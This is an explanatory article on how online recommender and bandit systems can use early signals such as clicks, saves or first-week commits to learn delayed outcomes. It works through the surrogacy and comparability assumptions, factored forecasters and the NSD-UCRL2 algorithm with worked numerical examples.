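# Optimising delayed long-term metrics through early signals, and when the inference is valid

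## Delayed rewards and the signals that arrive first

Operators of online systems often want to improve an outcome that arrives long after the system acts. A bookshop recommends an ebook today and learns months later whether the customer finished it. An advertiser pays to display an ad now and sees any sale days later. In the meantime, the system records whether the customer clicked, downloaded the book, or flagged it as unsuitable. Researchers in machine learning, medicine and economics have asked how far such intermediate signals can stand in for the delayed outcome, or target metric, and when it is valid to infer that outcome from them.

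The problem is common in industry. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. The participants all agreed that platforms care most about long-term results, and that a typical experiment ends too early to observe them. In their standard example, a platform changes a ranking algorithm and wants to know the effect on daily active users six months later, but has only seven days of data on clicks, likes, comments and return visits.

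### The bandit problem

The multi-armed bandit is the usual mathematical model of a system that learns while it acts. The name comes from a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which a learner has K possible actions, also called arms, and T rounds. In each round, the learner picks one action and collects a reward drawn from that action's own fixed distribution, which the learner does not know. It never sees what rewards the other actions would have given. For example, when a news site chooses which headline to show each visitor, the headlines are the actions and a click is a reward of 1.

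Because the learner sees only the rewards of what it tries, it has to explore, spending some rounds on actions that may turn out badly. It also wants to exploit, that is, to choose whatever looks best so far. Regret measures how well it balances the two. Write μ(a) for the average reward of action a, and aₜ for the action in round t. Then

R(T) = T · μ(best action) − Σₜ μ(aₜ).

Suppose one headline draws clicks from 10% of visitors and another from 6%. A site that shows the weaker one to 200 of its first 1,000 visitors has a regret of 200 × 0.04, or 8 clicks. How regret grows with the number of rounds, T, matters most. If it grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps losing the same amount per round. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero and the learner is in effect finding the best action. One simple method tries all K actions in turn and drops an action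 once the data show, with high confidence, that another is better. Slivkins proves that this method's regret grows no faster than about √(KT log T).

This assumes that the averages stay constant. Real environments are often non-stationary, meaning that their probabilities change over time, as when a book comes into fashion or readers tire of it. The best fixed action is then a weak standard. Suppose two headlines have click rates of 10% and 2%, and the rates swap after 500 of 1,000 rounds. Showing either headline throughout earns 60 clicks on average, while showing the better one in each half earns 100. A learner that earns 60 clicks has no regret against the best fixed action, but a regret of 40 against the best action in each round. Regret against the best action in each round is called dynamic regret, and it is the natural measure when the aim is to keep up with change.

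### What a delay costs

Now suppose each reward arrives D rounds after the action that earned it. We measure the delay in rounds rather than days because, as Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019) explain in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, the harm comes from the number of decisions the system makes about an item before receiving any feedback on that item. On a popular service, a week's delay can mean millions of predictions about one new item.

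If the environment doesn't change, delay does limited damage, because late rewards are still good evidence. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows this with a wrapper around an ordinary bandit algorithm. The wrapper keeps a queue of arrived rewards for each action. When the inner algorithm chooses an action, the wrapper supplies a reward from that action's queue. If the queue is empty, the wrapper plays the action until a reward for it arrives. The inner algorithm therefore runs as if there were no delay. Each action adds at most a fixed amount to the expected regret: the gap between its average reward and the best action's, times the largest number of its rewards outstanding at any moment. In the headline example, with a gap of 0.04 and a delay of 1,000 rounds, that is at most 40 clicks, whether the site runs for ten thousand rounds or ten million.

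Guarantees are weaker in the adversarial setting, where the analysis allows rewards to follow any pattern. Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplied their bound on regret in this setting. Later work improved on this for bandits. As *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) summarises, delay adds a term to the bound in both settings, but the term grows with the length of the run only in the adversarial one. For a constant delay, that term is of order √(DT). Even this improved guarantee is relative to the best fixed action, so it gives little information about how well an algorithm adapts when the best action changes.

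Delay is most harmful when the environment also changes. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, point out that delay adds to a learner's regret again after every abrupt change. In the extreme case, the environment changes every D rounds, where D is the delay, so each reward arrives after the conditions it describes have ended and the learner has no information about current ones. Over T rounds, each of the T/D changes adds about D to the regret, for a total of about T, so no learning takes place. They also prove a lower bound of this kind for signal-agnostic learners, which ignore intermediate signals. Gradual change increases regret too. Baghi (2026), in *Pooling and Drift in Delayed Bandits*, proves that even a learner given the exact average losses from D rounds ago must incur regret that grows with the delay and with how far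 the losses drift in the meantime.

### Wait, substitute or predict

A designer has roughly three options: wait for the target metric, optimise an early signal in its place, or learn how the signal relates to the target and act on the prediction.

Most earlier research waited for the delayed reward. Joulani and colleagues used nothing observed between action and reward, and neither did Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), which dealt with conversions, such as purchases, that can follow an advertisement by up to a month. Chapelle modelled the delay itself to decide whether a user who had not yet bought should count as a failure or be left out of the training data because it was too early to tell. Waiting lets the learner optimise the right quantity, but it works poorly for new items, which may have had most of their audience before the first result arrives.

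Optimising the early signal removes the wait for the delayed reward. In *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (2017), Vernade and colleagues note that the web industry typically maximises click-through rate when it really wants conversions. They report that a click appears within seconds of an advertisement, while the sale takes hours or days. In *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang and Baldwin-McDonald (2025) describe a trade-off between waiting for the full reward, which may take several weeks and so slows learning, and using a short-term proxy, which reflects the long-term goal only imperfectly.

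The remaining option is a factored model, which splits the prediction into two parts and learns them separately. One part is p(s|a), the probability that action a produces signal s. The learner can update it at once, since signals arrive at once. The other is θ(s), the average reward after signal s. The learner can update this only when rewards come in, but it can pool the rewards of every action that led to s. The value of an action is then

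value(a) = Σₛ p(s|a) · θ(s),

the sum running over all possible signals. In the model of Vernade and colleagues p may change from round to round, while θ stays fixed. The part that moves is the part the learner sees without delay, and the late data concern something that holds still.

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A bookshop can recommend item A or item B, and its target is for the customer to read the book. It sees one of three signals straight away.

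| Signal | Chance of reading, θ(s) | Probability with A | Probability with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Clicked and left | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Clicked and saved | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Item A has twice the click rate of item B, 30% against 15%. But A's value is 0.28 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.0156, while B's is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.051, more than three times as much. A system that maximises clicks will quickly settle on A and lose about 35 readers per thousand recommendations compared with recommending B. More data will not help, because its estimate of the click rate is already right. A system that waits for the delayed reward will eventually find B, but it has to start again whenever tastes shift.

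The factored model can also estimate the value of a new item. Suppose the shop adds item C and shows it 200 times in a morning, and 170 customers ignore it, 12 click and leave, and 18 save it. With θ known from older books, the estimated value of C is 0.06 × 0.02 + 0.09 × 0.50, or about 0.046, before anyone has had time to read it. The sampling error of that estimate is about 0.010. The average of 200 actual reading outcomes would have an error of about 0.015, so the estimate from signals is both earlier and somewhat more precise. This holds only if θ is well known and applies to C.

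### The assumptions behind the formula

Without any assumption, the value of action a is Σₛ p(s|a) · θ(s, a), where θ(s, a) is the average reward among people who received a and then showed signal s. The factored model replaces θ(s, a) with θ(s), so the expected reward after a save is the same whichever book the customer saved.

That step is the surrogacy assumption: given the intermediate signals, and any known background features of the person, the target metric is independent of the action. With Y for the target metric, A for the action, S for the signals and X for the background features, the condition is

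Y ⊥ A | S, X,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, credit it to Prentice, who proposed it in 1989 in work on medical trials. The value formula strictly needs only a weaker version, that the average of Y given S and X does not depend on A, and Baghi assumes no more than this about the effect of the action.

The assumption fails if, for example, B is a long reference work that people save but seldom open, so that the chance of reading after a save is 0.05 rather than the 0.50 seen with other books. B's true value is then 0.001 + 0.005 = 0.006, well below A's 0.0156. A system that took θ from the other books would still estimate B's value at 0.051 and wrongly recommend B over A.

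According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), surrogacy requires that the action's whole effect on the target run through the signals, and that no hidden factor influence both the signals and the target. People tend to overlook the second condition. Devoted readers, for instance, save more books and also read more. If only devoted readers save book A because its cover is drab, while book B's cover also attracts casual browsers, then a save of A predicts reading better than a save of B, even if recommendations affect reading only through saves. Recording more signals makes the first condition more plausible, but a hidden common cause can remain. The paper warns that ignoring such a cause leads to overestimates of long-term effects, and possibly to a "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement rises while long-term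 retention falls.

The second assumption, comparability, concerns where θ comes from. The relation between signal and target has to be the same where the system learned it as where the system uses it. If G marks which of the two datasets a person belongs to, the condition is

Y ⊥ G | S, X.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states the two conditions together in this form. For a bandit, the two datasets are usually the past and the present, so comparability means that θ does not change over time. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) gives a business version, in which customers with the same content consumption and the same short-term retention and revenue should have the same distribution of long-term retention and revenue in the historical data and the new experiment. Suppose the bookshop introduces a one-tap save button, people save more casually, and the chance of reading after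 a save drops from 0.50 to 0.10 for every book. If the signal probabilities in the table stayed the same, the old θ would still rank B above A, correctly (0.011 against 0.0076), but it would overstate B's value more than fourfold. That error matters if the shop needs a forecast, but not if it only needs a ranking.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes both assumptions as invariance of the relation from short-term to long-term outcomes. Surrogacy requires this relation to be the same in the treated and control groups, and comparability requires it to be the same across datasets. Athey and colleagues also require the assignment of actions in the experiment to be as good as random once the analyst accounts for background features. A bandit learner can normally meet this condition because it chooses the actions itself and can record what it based each choice on.

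Athey and colleagues observe that an analyst can test surrogacy when the action, the signals and the target are all recorded for the same people. When one dataset has the actions and signals and another has the signals and the target, the assumption has no testable implications. A bandit learner eventually observes all three for each round, so it can compare what a save of A led to with what a save of B led to. It can do so only after D rounds, and it has no outcomes yet for a book added to the catalogue this morning.

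## Predicting ebook reading and code commits in two steps

Mann and colleagues, a team at the AI laboratory DeepMind, set out to handle new books in an online shop that wants to recommend ebooks its customers will finish within 90 days of purchase. When a customer visits, the shop draws up a short list of books and ranks them by the probability that the customer will finish each one. If the shop learns only from outcomes, it has to sell a new book for 90 days before it learns anything about it. It can guess from features the book shares with older ones, but large recommender systems also rely on each item's own record. One day after a purchase, though, the shop already knows the furthest page the customer has reached.

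The team asked how a forecaster could learn from such a signal when the shop has to score the book before the signal exists. They studied only prediction, in a setting where something else decides which book comes up next and the forecaster eventually learns each outcome, whatever it predicted. They left the choice of actions for later work, noting that several components of a production system usually make a decision together. Vernade and colleagues then extended the approach to a learner that chooses its own actions.

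### The factored forecaster

Mann and colleagues divide time into T rounds. In each round, the forecaster receives an item and assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The signal for that item then arrives, along with the outcome for the item from D rounds earlier. The signal has no delay in the theory, but in the experiments on real data it also arrives late, though well before the outcome.

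The theory assumes that each item a has fixed probabilities h(s|a) of producing each signal s. It also assumes surrogacy and comparability, so each signal has fixed probabilities g(y|s) of leading to each outcome y, whatever the item or the date. Items can come up in any order. The shop can add books every day, and demand can shift from one book to another, as long as each book's h stays the same.

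The probability of outcome y for item a is then

P(y|a) = Σₛ h(s|a) · g(y|s).

This is the factored model's value formula with a whole distribution of outcomes instead of an average reward. Here h is p(s|a), and g replaces θ.

The forecaster estimates h and g by counting. It keeps one table of signals for each item and one table of outcomes for each signal. In each round it does the following:

1. It turns the counts into probabilities and combines them by the formula above to make its prediction.
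2. When the signal arrives, it adds the signal to the item's table.
3. When an outcome arrives from D rounds ago, it adds the outcome to the table for the signal that came before it.

All books share the outcome tables, so a new book does not have to wait for outcomes of its own.

The theory uses the Laplace estimator to turn counts into probabilities. It adds one to every count before dividing:

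(count + 1) / (total + number of possible values).

Suppose the shop distinguishes four signals, and 2 of a book's first 16 buyers read beyond a third of it on the first day. The estimated probability of that signal is 3/20, or 0.15, compared with a raw proportion of 0.125. With no data, every signal gets the same probability.

The added ones matter because the paper scores predictions by log loss. If the forecaster gave probability q to the outcome that occurred, the loss is −ln q. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss would be infinite at a probability of zero, which the Laplace estimator never assigns.

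Here is a full prediction with invented figures. The shop knows from older books what the chances of finishing are, and 16 people have bought the new book.

| Furthest point after one day | Chance of finishing, g | Buyers of the new book | Laplace estimate of h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not opened | 0.02 | 6 | 0.35 |
| In the first tenth | 0.10 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Between a tenth and a third | 0.30 | 4 | 0.25 |
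| Beyond a third | 0.70 | 2 | 0.15 |

The factored forecast is 0.35 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70, or 0.212. A direct forecaster, which learns the relation between item and outcome without using signals, has no outcomes for this book yet, so its Laplace estimate is one half. If the true chance of finishing is 0.20, the average log loss per prediction is 0.693 for the direct forecast, 0.501 for the factored forecast and 0.500 for the best possible forecast. Over 1,000 predictions, the direct forecaster's total loss would be about 193 above the minimum, and the factored forecaster's less than 1 above it.

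### How delay and catalogue size enter the regret

Regret in this setting is the forecaster's total log loss minus that of the best fixed predictor, which under these assumptions is the formula above with the true h and g. Write N for the number of items, m for the number of signals and k for the number of outcomes. Mann and colleagues prove that a direct forecaster's regret is at most of order

(D + 1) · N · k · ln(T/N + 1),

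and that the factored forecaster's expected regret is at most of order

(D + 1) · m · k · ln(T/m) + m · N · ln(T/N).

In the direct forecaster's bound, the delay multiplies the number of items. In the factored forecaster's bound, they stand in separate terms.

With a delay of 1,000 rounds, 10,000 items, four signals and two outcomes, the direct bound without logarithms is 1,001 × 10,000 × 2, or about 20 million. The factored bound is 1,001 × 4 × 2 + 4 × 10,000, or about 48,000, roughly 400 times smaller. Including the logarithms for a run of 100 million rounds increases both bounds and lowers the ratio only to about 365. Both bounds omit constant factors, so the ratio is a rough guide.

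To show that the direct forecaster does badly, the paper relies on a lower bound that it credits to Joulani and colleagues. In the worst case, the regret of learning without signals is at least of order D × N, up to a logarithmic factor, and D × N is 10 million here. The two upper bounds cannot show this, because the direct forecaster's true regret might be far below its bound.

The proof of the factored bound uses the fact that the factored forecaster's regret is at most the sum of its regret in predicting outcomes from signals and its regret in predicting signals from items. The saving arises because the delay affects only the first task, which involves just four signals, so the forecaster can learn about the 10,000 items without delay.

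The saving is large only if requests for the same item come in bursts. Suppose instead that customers ask for the 10,000 books at random. Each book is then requested about once every 10,000 rounds. Since an outcome takes 1,000 rounds to arrive, the shop knows the result of one request for a book before the next about nine times in ten. When items come from a fixed distribution like this, delay adds to the direct forecaster's regret rather than multiplying it, so the signals save little.

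Now suppose the shop features each new book on its front page, and each draws 1,000 requests in a row. The direct forecaster makes all 1,000 predictions before the first outcome arrives, and then the next book replaces it on the front page. After 10,000 books, the direct forecaster has made 10 million predictions without any evidence about the book in question. The factored forecaster lacks evidence only for the first few requests for each book. Mann and colleagues argue that a marketplace with a steady stream of new products is closer to this case than to random requests.

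The number of signals, m, also matters because it multiplies both terms of the factored bound. A finer signal takes longer to learn about, but it may predict the outcome better. The paper suggests building facts about the item into the signal, such as the book's length alongside the number of pages read, since fifty pages is most of a novella but a small part of a long history. Splitting each of the four signals into three length classes would give 12 signals and triple the bound in the example to about 144,000, still far below 20 million. It would also make surrogacy more plausible, because books of different lengths would no longer have to share g.

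### A correction for each item

For the experiments on real data, Mann and colleagues replaced the tables with small neural networks. The direct forecaster used one network to predict the outcome from the item. The factored forecaster used two, one to predict the signal from the item and the other to predict the outcome from the signal.

In both real datasets, the team found that the signals did not always carry enough information about the outcome. They therefore built a third forecaster, which adds a correction specific to the item:

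P(y|a) = Σₛ (1 + δ(y|a, s)) · g(y|s) · h(s|a).

They call the correction a residual, and it is typically close to zero. In the bookshop example, customers read the reference work after 5% of saves instead of the expected 50%, so the right δ for reading it after a save is −0.9. A plain factored forecaster would keep predicting 0.50 after a save indefinitely. The residual version starts with the same error but corrects it as outcomes for the reference work come in. It therefore learns the correction no faster than a direct forecaster would, but it can use the shared estimate for a new item in the meantime.

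This works only if the shared estimate stays general. A network trained freely on items and signals together could attribute patterns common to all items to particular ones, and would then be of little use for a new item. To prevent this, the team trains the correction on a separate loss that does not update the part of the network that holds g.

*Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar split, but to estimate the long-term value of a new recommendation algorithm from old data. It expresses the expected long-term reward as the sum of a part that the signals predict and a part that depends on the action even after the signals are known. Surrogacy is the special case where the second part is zero. In synthetic experiments, the method had its largest advantage over other methods when surrogacy failed badly and the long-term reward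 was noisy. On data from large experiments at a music streaming service, it also estimated long-term results more accurately than existing methods that need no long experiment.

### Tests on synthetic data, GitHub and a marketplace

Mann and colleagues first tested the basic factored forecaster on randomly generated tasks with 1,000 rounds, a delay of 100 rounds, 10 items, four signals and five outcomes. They varied the order of the items, from blocks in which the same item came up for about 100 rounds in a row to a fully random order. When the items come in blocks, the first outcome for an item arrives only after the last prediction about it, so a direct forecaster with a separate record for each item can never use those outcomes in its predictions.

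When the signals were fully informative, the factored forecaster did about equally well in every order, while the direct forecaster did worse as the order got closer to presenting items in blocks. The team then replaced some of the signals with random noise. When 75% of the signals were genuine, the factored forecaster could still beat the direct one if items came in blocks, but when none were, it did much worse than the direct forecaster on most schedules. Random signals don't distinguish one item from another, so the factored forecaster makes nearly the same prediction for every item, even with more data.

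The first test on real data used GitHub, a website that hosts open-source software projects. The task was to predict whether a project would receive at least three commits, or recorded changes to its code, in the next three weeks. GitHub could use such a forecast to send a reminder to a project that is about to become inactive. The signal was the number of commits in the first week, grouped as none, one, or more than one. The data covered about 8,300 projects, each with commits on at least five different days between May 2017 and January 2018. The forecasters made one prediction every ten minutes, so each signal arrived about 1,000 predictions later and each outcome about 3,000 predictions later. For the first four and a half weeks, the test drew on projects with at most one commit in the past month. It then switched without warning to projects with two or more commits in the past week.

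For roughly the first three weeks, all three forecasters had the same loss. The factored ones already had signals, but no data linking those signals to outcomes until the first outcomes arrived. Early signals therefore help a running system handle new items, but help much less when a system starts with no outcome data.

The factored forecasters' advantage appeared after the switch. Both recovered at about week 5.5, one week after the change, when the first signals from the busier projects came in. The direct forecaster recovered at about week 8. Both factored forecasters ended with lower regret than the direct one, even though surrogacy did not quite hold. The same number of first-week commits led to different outcomes in quiet and busy projects. The residual version could learn this difference, so its loss stayed below that of the plain factored forecaster.

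The second test used records from a popular online marketplace, which the paper does not name. The aim was to predict whether a user who acquired an item would use it more than once and not delete it within seven days. The signal was the item's state after two days: deleted, never used, used once, or used more than once. The outcome was its state after seven days, in the same four categories. The team used 21 days of records from January 2018 to calculate how often each item produced each signal and which outcomes followed, then used these rates to simulate a prediction every 40 seconds. At that pace, the simulation makes about 15,000 predictions before the first seven-day outcome arrives.

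In a staggered schedule, five items new to the marketplace joined each day. Both factored forecasters beat the direct one, and the residual version did slightly better than the plain one. In a uniform schedule, the team picked 100 items at random from the records, and the mix of items shifted slowly. The plain factored forecaster lost to the direct one, for two reasons. The direct forecaster had time to collect outcomes for the items it was asked about, so early signals offered little advantage. Also, the same state after two days led to different results after seven days depending on the item, which the plain factored forecaster could not account for. The residual version did about as well as the direct forecaster. The uniform schedule was also easier, with lower regret for all three forecasters.

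This makes the residual version the safer of the two factored forecasters. It did better than the plain version in both marketplace schedules and on GitHub, and it matched the direct forecaster where the signals gave no advantage. The team tuned the shared settings, such as the learning rate, on the direct forecaster first, which seems fair to it. But the marketplace test put the direct forecaster at a disadvantage, because the networks received only an index number for each item and so it could not use a new item's features to predict how the item would do. A shop with good product descriptions might gain less from signals than the results from the staggered schedule suggest.

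Both tests also measure prediction accuracy on past or simulated behaviour. A shop cares more about whether it lists the right books first, and a forecaster can achieve a lower log loss without changing the order of the list. The paper leaves an analysis of ranking to later work.

### Which relation stays fixed

The GitHub result shows that g can differ between groups of items. It can also change over time, and later work on online shopping assumes that a different relation is stable. Yang and Zhan (2022), in *Generalized Delayed Feedback Model with Post-Click Information in Recommender Systems*, use what a customer does after clicking on a product as a signal to predict whether they will buy it, which may take days. They cite earlier data in which shoppers eventually bought about 12% of the items they put in a cart and less than 2% of the items they did not.

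Yang and Zhan factor the problem in the opposite direction from Mann and colleagues. They assume that the probability of each signal given the item and the eventual outcome stays fixed, or changes much more slowly than the purchase rate. They call this assumption critical and say that earlier methods depended on similar ones without stating them. A model can then infer the current purchase rate from the signals, provided that different purchase rates always produce different patterns of signals.

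The direction matters when conditions change. If a sale doubles the odds of a purchase, while buyers and non-buyers each use the cart as often as before, the share of carted items that people buy rises from 12% to about 21%. A factored forecaster that learned g before the sale would then predict too few purchases, while Yang and Zhan's assumption would still hold. If the sale instead leads people to put twice as many items in their carts, and they still buy 12% of them, g would still be right but Yang and Zhan's assumption would fail.

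In records from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, Yang and Zhan found that the signal probabilities given the outcome were more stable than the purchase rate. This supports their choice for this site but does not show how stable g was. As a precaution, their method gives less weight to signals that leave more doubt about the purchase and to signals that arrive later. It also penalises the model for moving too far from a second model trained only on true outcomes, which limits the harm a misleading signal can do.

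A system can also limit the harm by discarding what it learned from signals once the outcomes are in. In *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) predict how long a user will watch a particular streamer over the next three days. The early signal is the time watched in the first day or two. An auxiliary model uses it to estimate the three-day total, which serves as a provisional outcome for recent cases. Each day the system copies its main model, trains the copy on the provisional outcomes, uses it for one day and then discards it. The main model learns only from true outcomes.

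On about 13 million live-streaming records, this reduced the typical size of the error (the root-mean-square error) by 11% compared with a model that waited for full outcomes. Ranking improved much less, with one score rising from 0.790 to 0.794. On a set of short-video records, the error fell by only about 1%. When Zhang and colleagues kept the updates from provisional outcomes instead of discarding them, the error was about 1% higher, and the model fitted its training data better but predicted new requests worse in the later days of the test. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the early signals, and discarding the updates added a little more.

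## Recommending in a changing marketplace when rewards arrive late

Vernade and colleagues extended Mann and colleagues' approach to a learner that chooses what to recommend. This learner gets a signal only for the books it recommends, so it has to explore, and what it learns goes out of date as tastes change.

### What changes and what stays fixed

They use the factored model with K actions, S possible signals, and rewards between 0 and 1 that arrive D rounds late. The probability of signal s after action a, pₜ(s|a), now depends on the round t. The average reward after a signal, θ(s), depends on neither the round nor the action. The expected reward of action a in round t is therefore

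ρₜ(a) = Σₛ pₜ(s|a) · θ(s).

The signal probabilities change abruptly at Γ moments unknown to the learner and stay constant in between. Regret here means dynamic regret. In the bookshop, a book's popularity affects how many customers download it, but the chance that a customer who has downloaded it will read it stays the same. Vernade and colleagues call this a crude approximation of real systems.

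The model is useful because its two unknowns, pₜ and θ, can be estimated from different data. Suppose rewards take 10,000 rounds to arrive and tastes changed 2,000 rounds ago. Every reward received so far comes from a recommendation made before the change. A signal-agnostic learner therefore has no evidence about which book is best now, and will have none for another 8,000 rounds. A learner that uses signals has 2,000 rounds of downloads and clicks from after the change, which is enough to estimate the new pₜ. It can estimate θ from the old rewards because the change did not affect θ. If θ had changed, that estimate would be wrong.

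### How the algorithm chooses

The algorithm, NSD-UCRL2, adapts an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm called UCRL2. Both are optimistic, meaning that they value each action at the highest level the data plausibly allow, then take the action with the highest value. An action can have a high value because it is good or because there is little data on it. In the second case, the data from trying it soon correct the value.

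After trying each action once, the algorithm repeats these steps in every round:

1. For each action, it estimates the signal probabilities from the last W rounds only. The estimate p̂(s|a) is the share of the action's uses in that window that produced signal s.
2. For each signal, it averages all the rewards received so far, however old, and adds a margin for error. With N(s) rewards received after signal s, the upper bound is U(s) = min{1, average + √(2 ln(2TS/δ) / N(s))}. Here δ is a small error probability that the designer sets.
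3. For each action, it looks for the most favourable signal probabilities q that are still close to the estimate. It maximises Σₛ q(s) · U(s) over all q for which Σₛ |q(s) − p̂(s|a)| is at most √(2S ln(KWT/δ) / n(a)), where n(a) is the number of times it used action a in the window.
4. It takes the action with the highest resulting value, records the signal, and receives the reward from D rounds ago.

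The sum of absolute differences in step 3 is the L1 distance, and the set of all q within the permitted distance, or radius, is an L1 ball.

The margin on a signal's reward keeps shrinking as rewards arrive, because the algorithm never discards one. With 8,000 rounds, three signals and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.17 after 1,000 rewards and 0.08 after 4,000. The margin on an action's signal probabilities stops shrinking once the action fills the window, because n(a) can't exceed W.

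The optimisation problem in step 3 can be solved with a sort and a few subtractions. The algorithm adds half the radius to the probability of the signal with the highest U and removes the same amount from the signal with the lowest U. If that signal has too little probability, the algorithm takes the rest from the signal with the next lowest U. It adds only half the radius because moving 0.1 from one signal to another changes two probabilities and so uses up a distance of 0.2.

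Here is one such step for two books, with invented figures. In the current window, the shop has recommended book B four times as often as book A. The radius is 0.20 for book A and 0.10 for book B.

| Signal | Upper bound U | A, estimated | A, optimistic | B, estimated | B, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Clicked and left | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
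| Ignored | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Value of the book | | 0.120 | 0.175 | 0.140 | 0.1675 |

B has the higher estimated value, but A has the higher optimistic value, so the shop recommends A. If customers really save A only 10% of the time, more recommendations will shrink A's radius and bring its optimistic value below B's. Later, as those recommendations drop out of the window, A's radius widens and the shop tries A again. The algorithm has no separate test for changes in taste, so it relies on this regular retesting to detect them.

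### Paying for the delay once

Vernade and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the regret of NSD-UCRL2 is at most of order

WΓ + T√(KS ln(KWT/δ) / W) + √(T(S + ln(1/δ)) ln(TS/δ)) + S(D + 1).

Each term has its own source:

| Term | Where the regret comes from |
|---|---|
| WΓ | For W rounds after each change, the window mixes old and new signals, and the learner can lose up to 1 per round. |
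| T√(KS ln(KWT/δ) / W) | Between changes, W rounds of data still leave some error in the signal probabilities. |
| √(T(S + ln(1/δ)) ln(TS/δ)) | The learner has to estimate θ from noisy rewards. |
| S(D + 1) | The learner has to wait for the first rewards after each signal. |

A longer window increases the first term and reduces the second. The two balance when

W = (T/Γ)^(2/3) · (KS ln(KT/δ))^(1/3),

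and both are then of order T^(2/3) · (ΓKS ln(KT/δ))^(1/3).

The delay D appears only in the last term, which does not contain the number of changes Γ. When tastes change, the learner has to relearn the signal probabilities, but it sees signals immediately, and what it learned about θ from delayed rewards is still correct. The factor S covers the worst case, in which new kinds of signal appear one after another and the learner has to wait for rewards each time. If every signal occurs regularly from the start, the learner waits for roughly one delay in total.

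A signal-agnostic learner has no such protection. For any such learner, Vernade and colleagues show that there is an environment in which its regret is at least of order

min{T, √(K(Γ + 1)T) + (Γ + 1)D}.

The proof assumes that the learner is told when each change occurs, which helps it by letting it restart at the right moment. The changes divide the run into Γ + 1 stretches of equal length, and the rewards in one stretch carry no information about the next. In a stretch of length l, an ordinary bandit learner must lose on the order of √(Kl) in the worst case, and waiting for the first reward adds D. Summing over the stretches gives the bound, in which the number of changes multiplies the delay.

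Suppose a site makes 100 million recommendations, choosing among 10 items, with four possible signals. Tastes change 99 times, once every million rounds, and each reward arrives a million rounds late. Since each stretch between changes is only as long as the delay, the lower bound for signal-agnostic learners is of order 100 million, and they may learn nothing useful. For NSD-UCRL2 with δ = 0.05, the balanced terms come to about 9.8 million, the delay term to 4 million and the term for estimating θ to about 0.1 million, for a total of about 14 million. These figures leave out constant factors, so they are only a rough guide. The window is about 99,000 rounds, so after each change the learner in effect spends up to that long relearning, instead of waiting a million rounds.

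If nothing changes, the designer can set W = T, and the bound becomes roughly √(KST) plus S(D + 1). Delay then has the same kind of additive effect as in ordinary stationary bandits.

A further result covers cases where the best action is always ahead by at least a gap Δ. With a window suited to Δ, the regret is of order √(ΓT/Δ) + D, leaving out logarithms and the numbers of actions and signals. The bound also includes a term for rare signals, which grows as the smallest probability of any signal under an inferior action shrinks. If one recommendation in 10,000 leads to a refund request, the shop needs a very long time to learn what a refund request implies about reading.

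### The price in signals

The number of signals affects every term in the guarantee except the one for refilling the window at a given W. It multiplies the delay, and it increases the balanced terms roughly in proportion to its cube root and the term for estimating θ roughly in proportion to its square root. The delay term is smaller than the signal-agnostic one only when changes outnumber signals. With 50 signals and 9 changes, NSD-UCRL2 has a delay term of about 50D, while the signal-agnostic lower bound has 10D. This doesn't prove that NSD-UCRL2 would do worse, because its actual regret may be well below its upper bound. Vernade and colleagues could not say whether a large number of signals actually increases regret or only makes the analysis looser.

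*Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) answers part of this question for an easier standard, the best fixed action. Its method uses an ordinary algorithm for delayed bandits but shortens the delays in its feedback. If the learner already has at least D rewards for a signal when it appears, the method gives the algorithm an estimate of that signal's average reward in place of the actual reward. Otherwise it waits for the actual reward. The total delay is then at most of order SD², however long the run, compared with DT without signals.

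The resulting regret is of order √((K + min{S, D})T), up to logarithmic factors, compared with √(KST) for NSD-UCRL2 in the stationary case. With 10 actions (K), 20 signals (S) and a delay of 1,000 rounds (D), the bound is about 2.6 times smaller, because the number of signals is added to the number of actions instead of multiplied by it. Esposito and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(min{S, D} · T) when the signal probabilities may follow any pattern, so some dependence on the number of signals is unavoidable in that case. Once there are more possible signals than rounds of delay, signals no longer improve the guarantee.

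They also compared their method with NSD-UCRL2 in a simulation with four actions and three signals. The simulation switched back and forth between two sets of signal probabilities, and their method had lower regret. This does not settle which method is better for a shop that needs to follow changing tastes, because their guarantee is relative to the best fixed action. They expected their approach to extend to dynamic regret, but that would require an algorithm for ordinary delayed bandits with a dynamic regret guarantee, and they knew of none.

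### Setting the window in advance

To choose W by the formula, the designer has to know how long the system will run and how many times the environment will change. A shop rarely knows the number of changes. If it expects 10 and gets 80, its window will be four times too long.

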